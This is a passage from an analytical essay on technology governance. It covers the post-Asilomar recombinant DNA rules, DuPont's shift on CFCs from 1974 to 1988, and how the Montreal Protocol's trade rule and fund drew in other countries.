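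### One experiment under the rules

Mertz's abandoned plan to copy SV40 in *E. coli* shows how the rules changed. In July 1974 the experiment fell under Type 2, so laboratories were to defer it. After Asilomar, a laboratory could run it only under moderate-risk conditions and with bacteria and plasmids shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Biologists were still developing such bacteria and plasmids in February 1975, so the laboratory had to wait a little longer.

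A laboratory studying a tumour virus could start sooner if it used only purified pieces of the virus that demonstrably did not cause tumours. It could then work with existing plasmids, still under moderate-risk conditions, and move the work to a low-risk laboratory once safer organisms were available. Biologists who wanted to get on with their research therefore had a reason to develop those organisms.

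The NIH was stricter about viruses than the conference had been. In 1977 American scientists could copy DNA from adenoviruses, a common family of animal viruses, in *E. coli* only at P4, the highest level of physical containment, while French scientists could do so at P3. In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations that December, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. By then, work that scientists had agreed to stop in 1974 had become fairly ordinary.

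Part of the moratorium continued after the Asilomar conference. The conference still deferred the copying of toxin genes, which the 1974 panel had included in Type 1. It also deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and any work with more than ten litres of culture that could yield a harmful product. The conference therefore replaced a short list of deferred experiments with graded rules and another short list, although people often remember it as the end of the pause.

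### The NIH guidelines and their gaps

An NIH advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement almost immediately, and the agency issued its full guidelines in 1976. The NIH funded most of the research, and it had the scientific authority to set standards because it was itself a leading laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Laboratories that broke the guidelines risked losing their grants, which gave them a far stronger incentive to comply than they had under the moratorium.

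The incentive did not apply to research without government funding, as critics pointed out at a public hearing before the guidelines came out. Stanford offered a partial remedy in June 1976, when Cohen said the university would require companies that licensed its patent to follow the guidelines.

Accounts differ on how well private firms behaved. Grace found that they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during the race to make insulin. The two views are partly compatible. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, which Boyer was reluctant to use. Genentech therefore paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which was exempt because the rules were aimed at unknown fragments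 of animal and viral DNA. The company avoided much of the burden of the guidelines without breaking them, and its scientists got bacteria to produce insulin in 1978.

The best-documented breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco, where the researcher Axel Ullrich began cloning the rat insulin gene with the plasmid pBR322 in January 1977. The NIH had approved the plasmid but had not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich had apparently confused the two. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February, but the group kept studying the bacteria it had made before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread.

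The group's paper in *Science* described the experiment with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the group finished the work. Some people suspected that the experiment had not happened as described. If they were right, publication is a less reliable check than it appeared in 1974, because it exposes a breach only when researchers report their methods honestly. The race had also changed attitudes. According to one observer in Boyer's laboratory, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

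### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation of the rules

The scientists at Asilomar had hoped to keep control of the rules, but the publicity made this harder. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Al Vellucci, suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster, and the city council held a hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted for its own three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

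The board, made up mostly of non-scientists, spent months visiting laboratories and hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, and came to much the same conclusion as the NIH. On its advice, Cambridge became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA, with a law that largely repeated the NIH guidelines, as Distillations reports. Unlike the NIH, the council could make the rules apply to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research.

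Some members of Congress wanted to go further. One proposal would have punished violations of the guidelines with fines of up to 50,000 dollars and imprisonment, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with a majority of non-scientists to license laboratories. Legislators had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but Congress passed none that regulated the research. Berg, who spent much of this time arguing against legislation, told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues.

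International competition created pressure against stricter rules. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, recommended that most European countries adopt the American guidelines, but it treated them as an upper limit. While the NIH was finishing its first version, Weissmann told the agency that EMBO would consider any further tightening unwarranted. The science journalist Nicholas Wade called this influence a kind of "veto power". In December 1977 an EMBO official told an NIH hearing that European scientists were already doing studies that the American rules prevented. The revised guidelines of 1978 shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

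Scientific findings, as well as competition, contributed to the change. Biologists had found that genes in higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made it less likely that a stray animal gene would work in *E. coli*. To measure the danger, EMBO scientists put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into plasmids and tested whether the result infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was more infectious than the viral DNA alone, and most were much less so. Several governments had already relaxed their rules by then, but the results supported their decision.

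### Was it a success?

The organisms that the scientists feared never appeared, and biologists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe. This makes it hard to judge whether the precautions worked. If the research was harmless, the moratorium prevented no harm, and laboratories could have ignored containment without noticeable consequences. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

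She considers what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The Asilomar rules might therefore have been adequate for moderate hazards but nearly useless for extreme ones.

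It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the hazards had looked worse. Many wanted to continue their research, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

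Critics also object to what the conference left out. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Military uses were not on the agenda, though one working group warned about them and recommended an international ban. Baltimore himself thinks that attention to engineered organisms probably distracted people from natural ones, which he considers more promising as weapons. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that society should weigh the risks against the benefits and that they were not competent to do so.

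Some critics go further and argue that the scientists were mainly trying to head off regulation by outsiders. There is good evidence that this was one motive, since people who attended have said so. Defenders reply that rules written by scientists were better informed than legislation would have been and easier to relax when the evidence changed. The rules were certainly easier to relax, but whether they were better depends partly on the hazard, because flexible rules written by the people they restrict are less reassuring when the danger is real.

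Berg and Baltimore also defend the narrow agenda. They believe the participants could agree only because the discussion kept to scientific questions, and that the same approach does not suit disputes that are mainly about values, such as the one over stem cells. Berg adds that scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. He and the geneticist George Church count better laboratory safety among the most important results, because many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Better safety was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

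Berg also thought timing was important. He told Grace that Congress lost interest in banning the research once people saw its commercial prospects, and that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies become involved. The scientists only just managed this in 1974. Stanford's patent application was already under way, and Genentech was founded less than two years later.

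## Why did DuPont defend CFCs for twelve years and then give them up?

Berg wanted scientists to find common cause with the public before companies became involved. That was impossible with CFCs, because DuPont had been selling them for decades when scientists first suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. The company opposed most restrictions from 1974 until September 1986, when it supported international limits. It took another eighteen months to promise to stop production.

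DuPont's reasons matter for any comparison with other industries. If evidence of harm was enough to change its mind, a similar discovery might move other companies too. But if DuPont expected to earn more from the replacements than from CFCs, its decision is a poor guide to how companies with nothing else to sell would act.

### A pledge with open terms

In the 1920s, General Motors' laboratories developed the CFCs that DuPont sold as Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, and electronics companies also came to use them for cleaning parts. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put DuPont's share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By then buyers chose CFCs mostly on price, and DuPont's size gave it a large advantage over smaller producers.

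The scientific case against CFCs began when James Lovelock, a British scientist, measured the gases in the atmosphere and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, worked out where the gases would go. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. When Molina and Rowland published this theory in 1974, nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

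Irving Shapiro, a lawyer, became DuPont's chairman the same year. He thought the chemical industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law, and he preferred to help write the laws. DuPont and other chemical companies paid 3 to 5 million dollars for several years of academic research on CFCs, and DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. Meanwhile, its officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The company printed a similar promise in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975.

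DuPont never specified in its pledge how strong the evidence had to be, how large a threat counted as significant or who would decide. In practice DuPont decided, and thirteen years later its chairman could cite the pledge in the same letter in which he refused to stop making CFCs.

The company also campaigned against regulation, arguing that restrictions would be costly and that the science was too uncertain to justify them. One spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than 8 billion dollars a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. The environmental group Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, describes the campaign as a strategy of denying the problem, delaying regulation and then dominating the market for replacements. The argument from uncertainty was reasonable in 1975, when the theory was a year old, but it became less reasonable as the years passed,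 because until 1986 DuPont treated doubt as a reason to keep selling CFCs rather than as a reason for caution.

### Losing the aerosol market

Customers moved faster than regulators. SC Johnson announced at a news conference in June 1975 that it would drop CFC propellants, and other large consumer companies then did the same. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required warning labels. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions, and two years later the federal government banned non-essential CFC aerosols, according to a Clinton White House account of the period.

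DuPont had hoped to sell spray makers a propellant that did less damage to ozone, but they switched to existing alternatives before the company could bring one out, and DuPont lost the sales. Companies that make a harmful product can have quite different interests in replacing it from the companies that use it.

The ban left American producers with more factories than they needed. Competition for the remaining customers then held CFC prices roughly flat, after inflation, for more than a decade. DuPont cut costs but could not restore its margins. Between 1974 and 1979, its CFC business earned after-tax profits of only about 1.6 per cent of sales.

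European producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays because their governments rejected the American approach. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. DuPont's managers believed that the company had lost heavily from a response to public fears that went beyond the evidence, while its competitors had lost little. That experience helps to explain why the company later insisted on international rules.

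### Why research on substitutes stopped

In 1980, soon after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols and eventually banning the gases. DuPont responded by helping to organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby had little to do, because most people had lost interest once CFC sprays were off the shelves and Ronald Reagan's administration did not want to regulate further. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy also lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent.

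DuPont spent 3 to 4 million dollars a year on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. Its scientists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the company stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". According to Greenpeace, DuPont suspended the research once Reagan took office because it knew that nobody would press it to act.

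These explanations are more compatible than they look. Without regulation, any company that switched to a more expensive chemical would have lost customers to rivals still selling CFCs. The change of government reduced the prospect of regulation, and so removed the only likely market for the substitutes. DuPont's critics can fairly reply that the company had lobbied for the conditions it then gave as its reason for stopping work on substitutes.

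When DuPont changed its position in 1986, it estimated that substitutes were about five years away, with much of that time needed for toxicity tests and factory construction. If it had continued its research on substitutes at even a modest level, some of those years might already have passed. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school teaching case, asks students why the company did not combine science, innovation and work with governments in the early 1970s. The same question applies to the early 1980s, when DuPont already had candidate chemicals to work on.

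### The ozone hole and the change of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, a thinning that became known as the ozone hole. Existing models had predicted a smaller decline, spread over many decades. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible.

The politics changed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole was much easier to picture than a gradual decline in ozone. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could not risk continuing to experiment with the atmosphere.

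Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected CFC output to keep growing by several per cent a year. In June 1986 Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of its Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, fed these higher production levels into models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report. In almost every scenario they tested, the models predicted significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should not rise any further, and senior managers agreed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

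DuPont announced its new position that September, after the Alliance had announced its own. In a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division, the company explained that it had thought there was time to wait for better science because world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Production had since returned to mid-1970s levels. Every model now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth would be safe. Glas concluded that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide and supported a United Nations protocol to do it.

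The statement was cautious in other ways. Glas still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, and cited measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. He did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole. He thought companies could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years, but only if markets or governments supplied "the necessary incentives", which neither had yet done.

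Maxwell and Briscoe consider DuPont's acceptance of a freeze the critical moment of the controversy. Companies in growing markets were unlikely to keep designing refrigerators and air conditioners around a chemical that might soon be scarce, so a limit on production pointed to an eventual phase-out, even though DuPont did not yet propose one. During the 1987 treaty negotiations, the EPA and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. DuPont supported the compromise, a 50 per cent cut, partly because its officials expected American legislation to be harsher.

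### Three weeks in March 1988

Soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, American research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic ozone hole. The compound forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, and its presence was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole. Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop making the gases if they proved harmful.

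Heckert replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by its pledge, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, supplied something close to that measure. It reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by between 1.7 and 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), an Australian assessment, notes that when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the consensus was that no damage had yet occurred. The panel had found losses above some of the most populated parts of the world, and the models did not account for their size.

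McFarland was the panel's only industry member. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended to Glas that DuPont end almost all CFC production. Senior management agreed in less than a week, and DuPont announced its decision on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reported that the company's own analysis showed the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if the treaty took full effect in five years instead of ten.

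DuPont supplied roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, but the sales it was giving up, about 600 million dollars a year, were only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Its announcement gave no date for the end of production. By August the company was aiming to phase out the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2000.

Substitutes were still at least five years away. The most promising one for refrigeration, HFC-134a, contains no chlorine but had yet to pass its safety tests. DuPont had recently found that a promising replacement for the CFCs that electronics companies used as solvents was highly toxic to laboratory animals. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed said in the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988). DuPont therefore had good reason to expect a replacement when it made its promise, but did not yet know that it could deliver one.

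### Four explanations and the dates

Observers have attributed DuPont's behaviour to new science, the profits it expected from substitutes, the threat of American regulation, and concern for its reputation or legal liability. The table compares each explanation with what the company did.

| What DuPont did | New science | Profit from substitutes | Threat of US regulation | Reputation or liability |
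|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fought wider limits, 1980 | Fits badly: the forecast loss was 16% | Fits: customers would not pay more | Fits badly: the EPA was proposing a ban | Fits partly: the public had lost interest |
| Stopped substitute research, early 1980s | Fits: forecasts fell | Fits: there was no market | Fits: the threat had receded | Fits: few people were watching |
| Backed world limits, September 1986 | Fits partly: new modelling, but no proven damage | Fits: limits would create a market | Fits: officials expected strict rules | Fits partly: the ozone hole had revived publicity |
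| Refused to stop, 4 March 1988 | Fits partly: the hole was in Antarctica only | Fits: substitutes were not ready | Fits partly: a treaty was already in hand | Fits badly: refusal looked like a broken promise |
| Promised to stop, 24 March 1988 | Fits: the panel had just reported | Fits badly: prospects had not changed | Fits partly: officials expected faster rules | Fits partly: the company wanted credit |

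DuPont always gave science as the reason. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988) that the company's position had followed the best available evidence over the years. Haas, a scholar independent of DuPont, also gives scientists a large role. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he drew on more than 35 interviews and concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers had influenced both DuPont and the American government, whose decisions then changed the choices facing everyone else.

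The timing in 1988 strongly supports this view, since nothing else important happened between Heckert's letter and the announcement. But science does not explain the whole record. In 1980 DuPont responded to the Academy's forecast of a 16 per cent ozone loss by organising a lobby. In 1986 it responded to a forecast about future growth by supporting worldwide limits, even though it believed that current emissions were causing no significant loss. The evidence was similar in kind, so something else must have changed. Heckert's refusal is also hard to explain, because by then scientists had evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. He may have thought that a loss confined to one remote region did not meet the terms of the pledge, which were vague enough to allow that reading.

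The commercial explanation accounts for more of the difference between 1980 and 1986. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, so even at the low end a company could sell a fifth as much and bring in the same revenue. The substitutes were also harder to make, which would limit competition and keep margins higher than on CFCs. Customers would not pay such prices voluntarily, but they might if governments restricted CFCs, especially since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore argue that DuPont supported regulation because it would create a market for the substitutes. According to Greenpeace, Glas said that with 3 billion dollars' worth of CFCs sold worldwide and 70 per cent of that about to disappear, there was "a tremendous market potential".

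DuPont also stood to gain from scarcity before any substitute was ready. The EPA projected that shortages under the treaty would bring the five American producers about 7 billion dollars in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988). An analyst told the newspaper that DuPont's CFC profits in 1987 were already 50 per cent higher than in 1986, and the company said it would spend most of them on research into alternatives. Scarcity explains DuPont's support for the treaty better than its decision to go further, because a producer who wanted high prices for scarce CFCs would prefer a lasting partial cut to a complete phase-out.

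Profit cannot explain the three weeks in March either, because the outlook for substitutes was no better on the 24th than on the 4th. DuPont also did not act in 1986 as if it were rushing to exploit a new market. Until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, it spent a much smaller share of revenue on research in its CFC business than in its other businesses. That may have been prudent, because the market did not exist until governments created it. Bedsole's testimony is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had settled its commercial strategy two years earlier, so managers had little need to discuss money that week.

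The profits also turned out to be less secure than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a replacement. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, substitutes that still contain some chlorine and that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. DuPont may still have been seeking profit in 1986, but these setbacks show that it was taking a real commercial risk.

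Fear of American regulation fits DuPont's 1986 decision particularly well. The company had already lost sales to a national ban that spared its European competitors, and an international treaty was the obvious way to avoid another national ban. The threat was credible. Senators introduced bills to restrict CFCs in 1987, and at a hearing that May the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, told Senator John Chafee that his bills had helped in the ongoing negotiations for a strong treaty. But DuPont had faced a similar threat in 1980 and fought it. The difference was probably that its lobbyists had a good chance of winning in 1980, but the ozone hole had made that unlikely by 1986.

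The influence of regulation on DuPont's decision in March 1988 is difficult to separate from that of science. DuPont officials recognised that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to tighten the timetable, and the company could use an announcement to tell customers to hurry. But legislation alone cannot explain why DuPont acted within days, since Congress would have taken at least months. The company could have waited for a new law or a treaty revision, as some competitors did.

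Reputation had mattered to DuPont since SC Johnson's customers began to worry about spray cans. Many people regarded the senators' letter as an embarrassment for a company proud of its environmental record. DuPont officials denied that the letter had affected their decision, but when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated it. The company's vice-president for external affairs also wanted DuPont to get most of the credit, and he warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did nothing.

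Embarrassment explains the speed and publicity of the announcement better than its substance. If it had been enough, Heckert would hardly have refused on 4 March, when the senators' letter was fresh. Personal motives were probably real too. According to Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, Glas told the *New York Times* that his children had called the decision "fantastic" and that it felt good to be doing something important. Legal liability has the least support as an explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, report no concern about lawsuits over ozone, so it remains a guess.

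The most plausible account combines these motives. In 1986, expected regulation and the profits it would make possible persuaded DuPont that its future lay with substitutes. The panel's findings then persuaded it to give up CFCs sooner and completely. Mike Harris of ICI thought the 1988 announcement was no great change, because it had long been clear that eventually "there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around" (fully halogenated CFCs are the most damaging kind). DuPont would probably have stopped at some point even without the panel, though perhaps several years later.

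Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for DuPont to give up CFCs. That is hard to prove from one company, but the record from 1980 to 1986 supports them on the need for political pressure. In 1980 DuPont had evidence of a serious risk and several candidate substitutes, but these were not enough while it expected to defeat regulation.

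### Did the patents matter?

A popular theory is that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Toth, a commentator at the Daily Torch, notes that the EPA began banning Freon in 1978 and claims that DuPont's patent expired in 1979, after which the company could profit from a newly patented replacement. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patent expiry did not influence them.

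DuPont's denial is weak evidence by itself because the company had an interest in the matter, but the dates support it. The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so DuPont had sold the gases without patent protection for about forty years before giving them up. The 1978 aerosol ban also fits the theory badly. DuPont had fought the restrictions, had no replacement propellant ready and lost a large part of its CFC business. Its main replacement for refrigeration was still undergoing safety tests ten years later.

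A more careful version of the argument concerns the new products rather than the old patents. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, said that the chemical industry supported the treaty because unpatented CFCs were giving way to newer and more profitable compounds. The denial does not address this. Any company with the right equipment could make CFCs, but only a few had the expertise and money to make the substitutes. DuPont and the other large producers also successfully resisted rules that would have forced them to license the technology to developing countries. Exclusive technology was therefore probably part of the attraction, even though the expiry of the original patents did not trigger the change.

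### Why European producers were suspicious

In 1986, after defending CFCs for twelve years, DuPont suddenly wanted a worldwide limit on them. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, European companies feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. If it had, the limit would restrict what its competitors could sell and leave DuPont with the best alternative. The worry resembles the "closed shop" charge against the Americans over the 1974 moratorium.

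The Europeans' suspicion that DuPont had made a breakthrough on substitutes was mostly wrong. DuPont had abandoned its research in the early 1980s, and in both 1986 and 1988 it estimated that substitutes were about five years away. But the Europeans could not easily check this. DuPont had promised to share its assessment of the technically viable substitutes with the EPA and its customers, but the promise did not mention its competitors. The Europeans were right that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in the transition, although Maxwell and Briscoe think the large European producers had much the same long-term interest.

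American producers had already lost most of their aerosol business, whereas European companies were still selling CFCs for sprays and had more to lose from an early cut. Early in 1987 the European producers' technical committee reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that allowed some further growth. DuPont was distrustful too, and supported the treaty on the understanding that American officials would ensure that no provision gave European companies a competitive advantage.

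## How did the Montreal Protocol bind the producers that had not volunteered?

DuPont's promise of March 1988 covered only about a quarter of the world's CFCs. ICI, Atochem, the German company Hoechst and others made the rest. If DuPont had stopped alone, these rivals could have taken most of its sales and the ozone layer would have benefited little. New producers could also have started up in poorer countries, where demand for refrigerators was only beginning to grow.

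Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol six months before DuPont's announcement. The treaty limited what companies in its member countries could make and gave other countries reasons to join.

### What governments agreed, and how they tightened it

The original text, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The table gives its main terms for CFCs and what happened to them.

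| Term | The 1987 text | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts | Hold consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998 | Complete phase-out, set for 2000 and later for 1996 |
| Entry into force | At least 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | In force on 1 January 1989 |
| Trade with non-members | No CFC imports from them after a year, and later no imports of products containing CFCs | Members never had to use the threat |
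| Developing countries | Ten years' delay for those using less than 0.3 kg a person | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Money | A general undertaking to help with aid and credit | Multilateral Fund, created in 1990 |

The cuts applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone would have let a country close its factories and import the same gas from a non-member. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating consumption, so a country that sold 1,000 tonnes to a non-member had to use 1,000 tonnes less at home.

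Governments could tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided that the countries in it accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them, six months after notification. Adding a new chemical took longer because it required an amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it, as the United Nations handbook on the treaty shows.

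Members used the quicker procedure twice within four years. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They acted on advice from panels of scientists and technical experts, some of whom came from the industries concerned.

### How the trade rule made free riding costly

The best-known explanation of why countries joined the Montreal Protocol comes from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, summarises it as a carrot (payments to developing countries) and a stick (the threat to restrict trade).

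To see how the stick works, suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten give them up, each gains 20 at a cost of 10. But a country gains only 2 from its own decision to give them up, so it is 8 better off keeping them, whatever the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

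Now suppose that members stop trading in CFCs and related products with non-members, and that this trade is worth 2 to a country per partner. A country then loses its trade with non-members if it joins and with members if it stays out.

| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, no trade rule | Gain from joining, with trade rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −26 |
| 3 | −8 | −14 |
| 6 | −8 | −2 |
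| 7 | −8 | +2 |
| 9 | −8 | +10 |

When seven countries have joined, the eighth still bears the net cost of 8 and loses trade worth 4 with the two countries left outside, but it keeps trade worth 14 with the seven members, so it gains 2 by joining. The last two countries gain more. Once all ten are in, any country that left would lose 10, so nobody has to watch for free riders.

The trade rule makes joining first more costly. In the example, the first country to join loses 26 instead of 8, so a trade ban alone could leave every country waiting for another to begin. The threshold for entry into force deals with this, because no country is bound until enough have ratified. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) interpret the Montreal threshold as a minimum set with the tipping point in mind. The United States ratified in April 1988 and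 the European Community in December, two weeks before the treaty took effect.

A threat to restrict trade works only if others believe it. Barrett thinks this one was believable because members feared that CFC production would move to non-members, which gave them their own reason to impose the ban. The treaty also exempted non-members that could show they were meeting its limits, so a country could avoid the ban without signing.

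Governments could not extend the threat to products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the gases. They had planned to consider banning these products, but experts concluded that a ban was not feasible. Proposed AI treaties would face a similar problem if it were hard to tell from a finished product how a company had made it.

Linking trade to a shared good can also fail. Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders can retaliate with their own trade restrictions, the link can at best create a situation like the one in the table, in which universal membership and no membership are both stable. In their laboratory experiment, groups tried the link less often when it needed enough votes to take effect than when any one player could impose it on the whole group, but they were more likely to end up cooperating and did better overall. This supports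 the Montreal design, though laboratory players face much smaller stakes than governments do.

### Was it the trade rule, the money or the circumstances?

Members never had to impose the trade ban, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), who found that, because of the trade restriction, ratification by some countries caused others to ratify. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how non-members' market for refrigerants shrank as each new member joined. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that much of the CFC use in developing countries was in factories that were owned by multinational companies based in member countries or that exported to rich ones. A trade ban would have affected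 those factories quickly.

When countries joined suggests that money mattered too. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, but China and India had not joined by the end of 1989, when the trade provisions were already in force. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer members agreed to the Multilateral Fund. The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense of using a substitute rather than the whole cost of a new factory. Barrett put total contributions at more than 2.5 billion dollars by 2009.

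China and India could have undone much of the treaty by staying out, because they would then have had no limit on their CFC use. Even the treaty's limit of 0.3 kg a person would have allowed the two countries, with nearly two billion people between them, to use almost 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world consumed in 1986.

Barrett argues that the Fund's payments and the threat of a trade ban depended on each other. Because the Fund covered their costs, developing countries were no worse off for joining than if there had been no treaty, which made the threat seem fairer. That seems right, although it makes the separate effect of the trade rule even harder to measure.

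Other writers put more weight on technology. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* points out that DuPont had identified the refrigerant HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. On this view, governments could agree because they knew something would replace CFCs. But in 1988, eight years after the patent, the industry still did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would begin production by the end of 1990. The treaty probably sped up the work by assuring DuPont of a market.

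The other main objection is that the United States had good reason to act alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued this from EPA estimates of the time, which put the treaty's benefits to Americans at more than 3.5 trillion dollars, largely from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, and the cost at about 21 billion. The estimated benefit of acting alone was still well over a trillion dollars. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists this incentive among the reasons why ozone was an easier problem than it looked. Figures that reach so far into the future are very uncertain, but the benefit could be fifty times smaller and still exceed the cost.

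The American government therefore did not face the dilemma in the invented example. Barrett accepts much of this and calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable". He notes that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. But the objection better explains why the United States wanted a treaty than why nearly every other country joined. Even a government that would have acted alone needed a way to stop production from moving abroad.

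### Companies that moved faster than the treaty

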